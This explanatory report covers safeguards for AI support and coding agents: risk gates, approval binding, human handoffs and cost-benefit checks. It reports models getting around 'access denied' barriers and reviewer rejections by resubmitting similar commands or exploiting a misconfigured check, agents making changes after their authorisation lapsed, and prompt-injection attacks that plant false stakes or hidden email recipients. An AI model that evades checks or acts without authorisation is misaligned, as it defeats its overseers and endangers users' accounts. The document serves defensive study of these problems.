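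| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped the older model, Sol, a lot and the newer one, Astra, only a little. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so mistakes should be less frequent in ordinary use. Even so, an operator could not rely on the instruction alone to protect an account where one mistake would be a disaster.

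Models also sometimes try to get around restrictions. In another test, each model encountered a barrier such as an "access denied" error partway through a task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to finish the task another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says most of these situations had low stakes, and it ran the test without the outside controls that would have stopped many of the attempts.

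Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), addresses this habit by ranking human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down. A support agent trained this way would leave an owner locked out if the only alternative were to evade a check. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September 2026, so nobody knows how well models would follow it. Microsoft plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

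A check outside the agent can stop some unsafe actions that instructions fail to prevent. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to examine certain commands before they run and block those it classifies as unsafe. The developer site Tenten reports that on an OpenAI test of computer use, Auto-review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra.

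The agent may still try to get past the check. After Auto-review rejected a command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a very similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured check. Astra made no such attempts. A model that accepts refusals is therefore useful even to an operator with strong checks, because checks can have gaps their designers have not noticed.

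### A language model as the judge

Auto-review judges commands one at a time. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, propose that a language model judge a whole task before the agent begins. Their design is for tasks that nobody foresaw and for which no written policy exists. It works as follows:

1. The agent submits its goal.
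2. The judge receives the goal, some fixed security principles (such as preferring read-only access) and a list of tools, each with a risk score that the organisation has assigned.
3. The judge lists the permissions the task needs, works out the task's composite risk and estimates its own uncertainty.
4. A separate program compares both numbers with thresholds and either approves the task or sends it to a security officer.
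5. After approval, another service issues a temporary digital token that covers only the listed permissions.

The simplest version of the composite risk, R, is the highest score among the tools in the plan. Uncertainty, v, runs from 0 to 1. The task goes to a person if

R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

where each θ is a threshold that the organisation chooses.

In the first of two worked examples, an agent's task is to isolate a compromised production database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and restoring the backup has 7.0, so R is 9.5. The situation is new to the judge, so its uncertainty, v, is 0.75. R is above its threshold of 8.0 and v is above its threshold of 0.6, and either is enough to send the task to a person. In the second example, the agent's task is to count the day's sales leads and post the total to colleagues. The risk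 scores are 3.0 and 2.0 and v is 0.10, so the task goes ahead.

Using two separate thresholds has an advantage over the formula that Shi and colleagues use, which divides trust by risk and so lets enough trust make up for high risk. With separate thresholds, the judge cannot approve a task above the risk threshold, however confident it is. A low-risk task also goes to a person if the judge does not understand it.

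If the judge leaves a dangerous tool out of its plan, R falls, but the token does not cover that tool, so the mistake does little harm. Miscalculating R is more serious, but avoidable, because ordinary software can find the highest number on a list. The uncertainty estimate is harder to replace with ordinary software. Fleming and colleagues suggest asking the judge several times, or asking several models, and measuring how much the answers differ. That could detect confusion but would miss a false story that convinces the judge every time.

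The risk scores can belong to tools or to resources, and this choice decides whether the design protects valuable accounts. If the score belongs to the email-change tool, R is the same for the dormant account and the head of state's account. To distinguish them, the operator would have to score each account and include that score in the calculation. Fleming and colleagues suggest storing earlier approvals and reusing them for identical requests, but the operator would have to do this carefully because an account's tier may have changed since the approval.

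Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave prompt injection aimed at the judge to future work.

### Facts an attacker cannot supply

An agent reads the customer's messages, web pages, documents and emails to do its job, and an attacker can write any of these. If the agent or a judge model infers the stakes from this material, the attacker can influence that assessment. For example, the attacker can describe a valuable account they want as an old spare, or plant a note saying that a database they want deleted is a test copy.

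Training has made such attacks less likely to work. OpenAI reports that in its internal tests of instructions hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that models resisted rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. At Astra's rate, about 21 of every 10,000 attempts of the same difficulty would still succeed. On a harder set of 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 tries per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. These results are excellent for an assistant that summarises web pages, but less reassuring for an agent that can change the email address on any account and that strangers can contact as often as they like.

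OpenAI tells developers that only the user's direct instructions count as permission, whatever a web page or document says. This rule works well for a personal assistant, but in a support chat the user may be the attacker.

The tier therefore has to come from records that the person in the chat cannot edit. The gate can use the account number to look up the tier in the operator's database, just as it would take a payee's identity from the payment order. The agent may supply the account number, since a false number only leads to a different account's record, but it should not supply the tier.

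The conversation can contain useful information for setting the tier. If a customer mentions that a former partner keeps trying to get into the account, the operator should want stricter checks. One way to use this information is to let the conversation raise the tier but never lower it. An attacker could abuse this to slow the real owner's account recovery, so an increase based on a chat should probably expire unless the owner confirms it.

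### Keeping a tool closed until the facts are in

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies this separation to the tools an agent can use at each step. Many agents have access to all their tools throughout a task, so an agent that only needs to summarise an email may also be able to forward or delete it. An attacker who wrote the email can try to make the agent do so. Under the paper's method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, software outside the model withholds such tools until the task needs them and somebody has authorised their use.

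Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be true before the agent can use it. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. If A is the set of facts a risky tool requires and S is the set established so far, the tool becomes available only when

A ⊆ S

which means that every fact in A is also in S. Only trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user or a check by the system, can add these facts. Text from an email or web page never can. If no trusted step can establish a missing fact, the tool stays closed and the system asks for outside help.

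The software also has to choose a route to the goal. It gives each route a score and picks the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Low-risk tools add 0 to a route's total risk, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4. The software picks the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. The operator sets λ, and a higher value makes the software avoid risk more strongly. For example, one route may have a single high-risk step and another four low-risk steps. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe one scores 4, so the software picks the risky route. If the required facts are missing, the gate blocks that route and the task stalls. With λ at 2, the risky route scores 9, so the software picks the safe one.

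Iyer and Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they wrote, which has 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of its tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. They added three versions of a malicious instruction to each of these tasks, making 240 attacks in total. Instead of a real model, they used a simple program that obeyed every malicious instruction whenever the tool was available. This is a harsher test, because a real model might refuse.

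| Tools available to the agent | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| All tools | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 100% |
| Those that can run at this step | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 25% |
| Those needed and authorised (λ = 2) | 0% |

The program still completed every ordinary task under the strictest rule. With λ at 0.5, it completed 89%, and the gate blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool. The attack results in the two bottom rows were the same with seven real language models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The extra authorisation steps made the models process about 17% more text.

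The 0% follows from the design, because an agent cannot use a tool it does not have. The 25% depends on how Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, since 20 of the 80 contained a risky shortcut. In a test where an attacker could forge the required facts, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the authorisation rule.

Some of the benchmark's facts are weak even when nobody forges them. For example, reading a file counts as approval to delete it, but an operator would want the owner to approve the deletion explicitly.

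### The Instagram email change under this rule

Risk-Aware Causal Gating attaches the risk level to the tool, so an operator would have to add the account's tier. The operator could do this by splitting the email-change tool into two versions. The ordinary version would require the fact "owner verified" and work only on ordinary accounts. Valuable accounts would need the protected version, which would also require "staff approved." The account database, which the agent cannot edit, would determine which version applies.

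Suppose a stranger asks the agent to link a new email address to @hey, one of the short usernames that thieves reportedly took in 2026.

1. The software looks up @hey and finds that it is in the protected tier. Neither required fact is established, so the agent has no tool for changing the address.
2. The agent can use a low-risk tool that sends a code to the address already on file.
3. The stranger cannot read that mailbox. The stranger may claim to have verified the account already, or to work for Meta, but only the program that checks the code can establish "owner verified". The request goes no further.
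4. If the real owner had asked, they would have entered the right code. The software would then have opened a tool for requesting staff approval, and the change would have waited for a decision.
5. If the real owner has lost the old mailbox, no automatic step can establish the first fact. The system reports that it needs a person, and the case becomes a human handoff.

For the dormant account, the correct code alone would be enough. The head of state's account would follow the same path as @hey.

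Whether this design would have stopped the 2026 takeovers depends on the program that establishes the facts. According to Meta, the recovery tool failed because software outside the model did not properly compare the requested address with the one on file. If equally faulty software had established "owner verified", the gate would have allowed the stranger's request on every ordinary account. Protected accounts would still have required staff approval, provided that check ran separately. With this design, the operator has to test a few small programs instead of everything a model might do.

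The real owner of one account could also pass the check that unlocks the tool, then ask the agent to change the address on somebody else's account. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their method does not stop an agent from using an authorised tool on the wrong target.

### Checking again at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, closes this gap by tying each approval to one exact change. The service that stores the data checks the approval in the same indivisible operation that makes the change, so nothing can alter in between. For an email change, the service could require all of the following:

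- The owner's approval is still in force.
- The facts behind the approval still hold, such as the address on file and the account's tier.
- Any earlier step, such as a waiting period, is complete.
- The account, the action and the new address are exactly those the owner approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the session or process that sent the request.

If the account moved into a higher tier after the approval, the second condition would fail and the agent would have to start again under the stricter rules.

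All five answers must concern the same approval. Suppose an owner approves a change, the account record is updated, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force but relates to the old record, while the withdrawn one relates to the current record. A system that checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current record will pass both checks, although neither approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, rejects the request because the answers come from different approvals.

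Real products have had problems of this kind. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something that the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. In the other five, an approval remained usable after something important had changed. For example, one product ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common the problem is among agents generally.

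One experiment used three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which the agent had to change an address, handle a return and cancel an order. The customer's authorisation disappeared just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks, and they received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database. When authorisation was checked at the moment of the change, no unauthorised change went through.

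The models could not have known in this test that the authorisation was gone, so they had not disobeyed an instruction. A larger experiment tested what they did when they could find out. Each model ran 36 tasks in which an approval or a related fact changed partway through. The table shows how many tasks ended in an unauthorised change when the service had no check of its own.

| Model | No signal | Notice sent to the agent | Status tool available |
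| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the tasks. The strongest models almost always respected a notice. A status tool helped much less, because most models seldom used it after the change. An operator that relies on the model should therefore send it the relevant facts instead of expecting it to look them up. A notice can still arrive too late, and only a check at the moment of the change solves that problem.

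The check can also block an action while still letting the agent finish its work. In a set of programming tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish code to a live system. All 12 attempts to publish there succeeded without the check, and none succeeded with it. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agent instead published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

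CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Unnecessary repeat requests for approval are a bigger problem than this delay. When an approval was tied to the whole record, a change to an unrelated field cancelled it, and the agent had to ask again. An operator could avoid some of these requests by listing only the facts that matter, but a change to a fact left off the list would not cancel the approval.

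The approval and the account record may also belong to different services. In that case, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a single-use permit that soon expires. If the owner withdraws approval after the service issues the permit, the change can still go through until the permit expires. For a valuable account, the operator would want the permit to expire very quickly.

### Authority that shrinks with the evidence

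An agent's general permissions can go out of date too. A company might let an agent handle email changes alone because it did well in tests, then replace the model or face a kind of attack the tests did not include. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that permissions depend on evidence and shrink when the evidence no longer applies.

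A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. A test result is valid if it is genuine and has not expired. It is applicable if present conditions resemble those of the test. The system uses the evidence that meets both conditions to decide which claims about the agent still have support, and a written policy turns those claims into permissions. These can never exceed a ceiling that the agent's owner has set.

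Shajari built a prototype for an agent that trades shares. The owner capped orders at $30,000, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. A test then moved the simulated market into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. Although the model, its tools and its passwords stayed the same, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier permissions when normal conditions returned.

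The response depends on the policy as well as the evidence. Given the same market change, a more tolerant policy allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the permissions, as intended.

The permissions also get a new version number each time they change. In a test, an order approved under version 1 failed once version 2 was in force, and the simulated broker never received it. This prevents an agent from queuing an action while its permissions are broad and carrying it out after they are narrowed. The version number was checked just before the order left the company's own system, so the test does not show that an outside broker would catch a change made a moment later.

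A support agent could have similar limits. Its operator might let it recover ordinary accounts alone, but require staff approval if the share of reset links sent to addresses not on file rises sharply. But somebody has to measure that warning sign and connect it to the permissions in advance, because Shajari's design does not detect new problems by itself.

### Deployment and benchmarks

Of these methods, only the product rules have been widely used by the public. The companies mostly publish results from their own tests, which do not show how often an agent harms a real user's account. OpenAI's closest evidence is a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI warns that internal use differs from external use. It also monitors Astra's tool use with customers, and those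 records could eventually provide better evidence. OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT agent that confirmations, refusals and watch mode do not remove every risk.

CommitGate is the closest of the four research designs to practical use. Santos-Grueiro connected it to unmodified versions of LangChain and OpenHands, two widely available toolkits for building agents. In one experiment, LangChain alone carried out all 28 changes that had lost their authorisation, and CommitGate blocked all 28 in matching runs. However, the accounts, approvals and services were built for the experiment. Of the other three designs, RiskGate uses simulated tools, Shajari's prototype traded with a simulated broker, and the model for assessing composite risk has only been proposed.

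None of the experiments compared how a gate treats valuable and ordinary accounts. An operator could make that comparison without putting customers at risk by running a gate in shadow mode, where it records its decisions but does not enforce them. If the operator later finds out which requests came from impostors, it can count, for each tier, the impostors the gate would have stopped and the owners it would have delayed.

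## What human approval and handoff add

A gate like the one around @hey passes a request to a person when the account is valuable, or when no automatic check can establish who is asking. That person might be the account's owner, the agent's user or a member of the operator's staff, and each can check different things.

The owner knows whether they asked for the change, which no database can confirm. But the operator has to reach the owner through a channel that was on file before the request, such as a registered phone or email address, because a number typed into the chat reaches whoever typed it. An owner who has lost access to both the phone and the mailbox can't answer.

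If someone tells a coding agent to tidy up a folder, only that person knows whether they wanted the old drafts deleted. But in a support chat, the user's identity is in doubt, so a "yes" from the user doesn't prove that the account's owner approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts two such failures from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked AI agents. In one, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both answers came from the stranger who had requested it. In the other, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify the owner by asking a chat account that the attacker might already have controlled.

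Staff can look beyond the conversation by calling a number in the company's records, asking the owner's colleagues, or noticing that this is the fourth odd request about a famous account today. A staff member who only reads the transcript has the same evidence as the agent and is no better able to identify who typed the messages.

### How carefully people approve requests

Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but the higher rejection rate suggests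 that people read plans more closely than commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in the session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

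The same commands also went to auto mode, where a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews them instead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a person check whatever the classifier let through would have raised the total blocked to 943.

Anthropic was choosing a default for its own product, and its testers had nothing to lose if a practice environment broke, so someone responsible for a real production database might check more carefully. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes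 changes to production systems themselves, which is somewhat at odds with how its testers performed.

Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but five testers in six missed the command even early in the session, perhaps partly because the prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command rather than its effect on the files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

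People's trust also depends on the agent's record. In the user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. That is sensible, but a good record probably makes people more willing, so an agent that has been right for months may get approval easily even when an attacker has deceived it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against reading repeated approval as trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

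### Showing the exact change

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the approval request. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker who controls the agent adds a blind copy to another address, and the agent's description of the email leaves out the copy but is otherwise accurate. When the researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as approvers, all 15 approved. All 15 refused when they were instead shown a card that listed both recipients, which separate software had produced from the actual command.

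They conclude that an approval protects an action only under two conditions. A compromised agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that then runs. The second condition extends the dynamic linking of payments to every detail of an agent's action. Their design, Agent Step-Up, would handle a change of email address like this:

1. The agent sends the request to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter.
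2. The gateway stores the full command and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. The owner opens a card on their phone. The gateway has built it from the stored command, so it gives the account and the new address as they really are. The agent's own explanation sits in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the owner agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a message that contains the digest.
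5. The gateway carries out the stored command once. If the agent sends different details, the digests don't match and nothing happens.

In tests, Agent Step-Up's binding stopped every attempt to swap the details after approval or reuse an old approval. The same attacks always succeeded when an approval covered only a session. Many developers' tools lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them someone could still change what would run once it had been approved.

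What the approver sees made a large difference as well:

| Test | Agent describes the action | Card built from the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that got past a simulated approver who compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that got past a simulated approver who trusts the agent's words | 54% | 54%, or 5% without the agent's explanation |
| Attacks that language models refused | 30% | 98% |
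| Harmless requests that language models refused | 0% | 16% |

Most of the harmless requests in the last row failed because the test emails contained placeholder text, which the models treated as suspicious. Without those cases, the figure would be about 2%.

These tests involved no people, so they show which attacks an approver could catch with each kind of request, not how often a tired owner would catch them. The second row matters most for a support agent, because the agent's explanation may repeat the attacker's story. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning. That could help reviewers who check the reasoning, but it could undo the card's benefit for those who take it as fact. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sensibly describe the action without recommending approval.

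Using a separate phone made no measurable difference, since none of the simulated attackers could tamper with the screen on the agent's own machine. A support agent's operator still needs the phone, because the card has to reach the owner rather than whoever is in the chat. If the owner has never registered a device, an impostor could try to register their own. Agent Step-Up therefore accepts a first passkey only with a one-time token delivered by a separate route. An owner who has lost every registered device is in much the same position, and staff have to handle that case.

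### Asking only when the stakes are high

If approvers pay less attention as requests multiply, a system could request approval only for actions on high-stakes accounts and assets. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a similar approach, with an approver who became more careless after each prompt in a ten-task session. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never requested approval, 35% when it requested approval for everything, and 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees.

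Selective prompts made approvals much more reliable, but the gap between 35% and 31% is small because the policy let harmful actions through without asking anyone. Those actions account for 25 of the 31 percentage points with selective prompts, and attacks that the approver accepted account for only about six. Selective asking therefore works only if the accounts and assets outside the strict tier really are low-stakes. The fatigue rates are assumptions, and the ranking of policies changes with them.

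Anthropic's experiment gives another reason for caution. If owners rejected dangerous account changes at the 17% rate it found early in a session, they would still approve five out of six, even if they seldom saw a prompt. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a once-a-year request to change the address on the owner's own account is easier to understand than a shell command and gives the owner more reason to care. Neither experiment tested real owners with rare, clear requests, so we don't know how much better they would do.

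An attacker can also bring the fatigue back by sending repeated requests about one valuable account. In simulations, this flooding always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when they were limited. Agent Step-Up allows one pending request per session and locks out a requester after three refusals. For account recovery, the lock should apply to the requester rather than the account, because otherwise an attacker could use it to keep the real owner out.

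*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of reducing approval prompts. "Always allow" options save interruptions but quietly widen what the agent may do. Only prompting according to risk promised both few interruptions and high security, and it was also the only approach not used in production. Anthropic's auto mode now comes fairly close to this approach, since its classifier is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions. The classifier also takes some account of what the action affects. For example, the same code upload can be routine or a leak, so the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

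Some people already divide their attention this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own code but switches to manual approval when the agent's work affects other teams, such as when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Kai is one satisfied customer in the company's promotional material, but his rule is reasonable because he can repair his own mistakes more easily than he can take back something a colleague has already read.

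### Help desks that let impostors in

Sending a case to staff carries its own risk, because criminals have repeatedly got into large companies by deceiving the people who reset passwords. In September 2025, the US Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks* announced charges against Thalha Jubair, an alleged member of a group known as Scattered Spider. It attributed about 120 intrusions to the group, with at least 47 US victims and more than $115 million in ransoms. The Record reported that nearly all the attacks in the complaint began with a call asking a help desk to reset a password. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors say Jubair tricked a help-desk representative at the US federal courts in January 2025, though these claims remain allegations.

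The best-known early case is the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the casino company. Scripps News' *Five defendants charged in connection with 2023 MGM, Caesars cyberattacks* reports that the hackers impersonated an employee on a professional networking site and then called the IT help desk. According to Cybersecurity Dive, MGM disclosed a social-engineering attack, which deceives people instead of breaking software, and losses of more than $100 million. Its rival Caesars said hackers had deceived an outside IT support vendor, Duo reported.

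Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. Clorox says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without verifying their identity, The Record reports. Its complaint alleges that over several calls, Cognizant staff reset passwords and MFA for an impostor without checking who was calling, according to SecurityWeek. In one transcript, the caller says they have no password and the employee offers to provide one. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow scope of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", Insurance Journal (2025) reports. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed.

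Even if staff had followed Clorox's rules, an attacker might still have gained access. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox says it required. Staff were to send callers to a self-service tool. If that was unavailable, they had to check the name of the caller's manager and a user name, reset the password, and then email the employee and the manager. An attacker can often find a manager's name online. The email to the manager was the most useful part of the procedure, but both emails went out after the reset, too late to prevent it. The employee's email also went to a mailbox that the intruder might by then control.

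Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the Co-op, a British retailer, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that attackers had impersonated a colleague and correctly answered several security questions to get the colleague's account reset (Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). They began misusing the account about an hour later. Automatic defences detected this within minutes, and the company avoided ransomware, but the attackers still copied members' personal details. Notifying the colleague on their own phone and delaying the reset by a few hours might have prevented the attack.

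Marks & Spencer's chairman, Archie Norman, described the attack on the company at the same hearing as "sophisticated impersonation" that also involved a third party (Business and Trade Sub-Committee). The attacker had a real person's details, but Norman did not say whether a help desk had reset that person's access. He said that with 50,000 people working on the company's systems, an attacker needs to be lucky only once. The company estimated its lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

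Persistent attackers can also get past a help desk that refuses them at first. Jubair and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026 to a 2024 attack on Transport for London (TfL). The attackers began by deceiving the help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. They already had partial login details from criminal marketplaces, and an officer of Britain's National Crime Agency said that resetting the second factor took "multiple attempts", Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. In *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026), the judge put the cost of repairs at about £25 million.

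These cases don't show that people are easier to fool than agents, because companies rarely announce the impostors they turned away, so nobody can work out a failure rate. Attacking a human help desk also takes longer than attacking Meta's recovery tool did. But a rule that hands over only high-stakes cases gives staff the accounts on which attackers will spend the most effort, and staff who are adequate for ordinary customers may not be able to protect those accounts.

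### What makes a handoff work

The reviewer first needs information that the requester did not supply. The account record should show when the contact details last changed, which tier the account is in and who else has asked about it recently. As with the gate for @hey, only the program that ran an identity check should report that the customer passed it.

Earlier refusals are particularly important because an impostor can call again. Suppose each staff member wrongly accepts a skilled impostor one time in ten (an invented figure). If every call starts afresh and the decisions are independent, Lohn's formula for repeated attacks gives the attacker a 41% chance of getting in within five calls and 65% within ten. The operator can prevent this by attaching the case to the account, so that the next reviewer sees the refusal and must resolve the reason for it. The agent must respect refusals too.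 In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. If staff refuse to change an email address, the gate should also block a change of phone number that would lead to the same result.

Staff need the authority to refuse a request, freeze the account or take another day to decide, without asking the agent's permission or fearing a penalty for deciding slowly. They also need the power to restore a genuine owner's access. Some victims of the Instagram takeovers could not find anyone to do this.

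That authority should not include skipping the procedure. A written rule works only if every employee follows it, even when the caller is charming, upset or apparently very senior. Software can block a reset until the required steps are complete, such as a call to the number on file and a code read back from it, so even an employee whom an impostor has fully convinced can't bypass them. An owner who has lost every channel needs a slower route that is just as fixed, such as an identity check in person. After its attack, TfL required all 28,000 employees to attend an office for a password reset, according to the National Crime Agency. An operator would struggle to do that for millions of customers, but it could arrange it in advance for a few thousand high-stakes accounts.

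A second approver helps for the same reason as in company payments, if they check something independently. Clorox's procedure could have required the manager to confirm the request before the reset instead of receiving an email afterwards. For a head of state's account, one staff member might examine the request while another calls the official's office on a number already on file.

Human review takes time, so the number of reviewers limits how many accounts can have it. Suppose an operator receives 200,000 recovery requests a month, each review takes 20 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 hours a month for reviews. If 1% of requests fall in the strict tier, the 2,000 cases take about 670 hours, or six reviewers. If a loose definition puts 30% in that tier, the 60,000 cases take 20,000 hours, or 167 reviewers. An operator with only six reviewers for the larger caseload will have either a queue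 lasting years or reviewers who approve cases at a glance, which brings back the fatigue the tier was supposed to prevent. Attackers can also add to the queue, so duplicate requests about one account should count as a single case.

The operator can measure how well its reviewers perform by sending them test cases, much as Anthropic's vendor inserted a dangerous command into each session. Some test callers should be impostors who have the kind of personal details that criminals buy, and others should play genuine owners who have lost their phones. The results for both groups should count, because a desk that refuses everyone would score perfectly on impostors alone. The Co-op had paid outside firms to simulate attacks before its breach, and Elsey told MPs that the exercises were very helpful but that a real attack puts people under different pressures. Reviewers will therefore probably catch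 somewhat fewer impostors in a real attack than in a test.

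## Stricter checks for some, or the same strict check for all

Every check takes time, whether a few seconds of an owner's or 20 minutes of a reviewer's. Before deciding which accounts should get a check, an operator can compare that time with the losses the check would prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

Consider a single request to change the email address on an account. Four quantities matter:

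- **p** is the chance that the request is illegitimate.
- **r** is the share of illegitimate requests that the check stops.
- **V** is the loss if an illegitimate request succeeds.
- **c** is the cost of putting a legitimate requester through the check, including their time and any staff time.

The check prevents a loss of V only if the request is illegitimate and the check stops it, so it saves p·r·V per request on average. The request is legitimate with probability 1 − p, and the check then costs c. It is worthwhile when

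p·r·V > (1 − p)·c

The figures below are illustrative.

| | Ordinary account | Valuable username |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance the request is illegitimate, p | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Share the check stops, r | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss if it succeeds, V | $200 | $500,000 |
| Average saving per request, p·r·V | $0.36 | $22,500 |

On the ordinary account, a $0.10 automatic check is worthwhile, but a $3 one would cost about eight times what it saved. On the username, a $50 human review is clearly worth the money. Cheap checks therefore belong on every account, and costly ones only on the accounts with the largest potential losses.

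The $500,000 figure is probably too high for most single usernames. Krebs on Security reported an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars for a number of stolen names, but didn't make clear whether this was for each name or all of them together. Even so, with the other figures unchanged, the $50 review would pay for itself on any username worth more than about $1,060.

The value of r matters more, and a check can look thorough while stopping nobody. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that describes a video of the Instagram attack. In the video, Meta's agent sends a verification code to the address the hacker supplied, and the hacker types the code into the chat. This proved that the hacker controlled the new address, but an impostor always does, so r was close to zero.

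An additional check is worth adding only if it prevents more loss than it costs, by stopping impostors who passed the earlier checks. Suppose the automatic check stops 90% of impostors and a human reviewer would stop half of the rest. For the username, the review saves 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $1,250 per request. For the ordinary account, it saves one or two cents, because the automatic check has already prevented most of the loss.

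### The case for tiers

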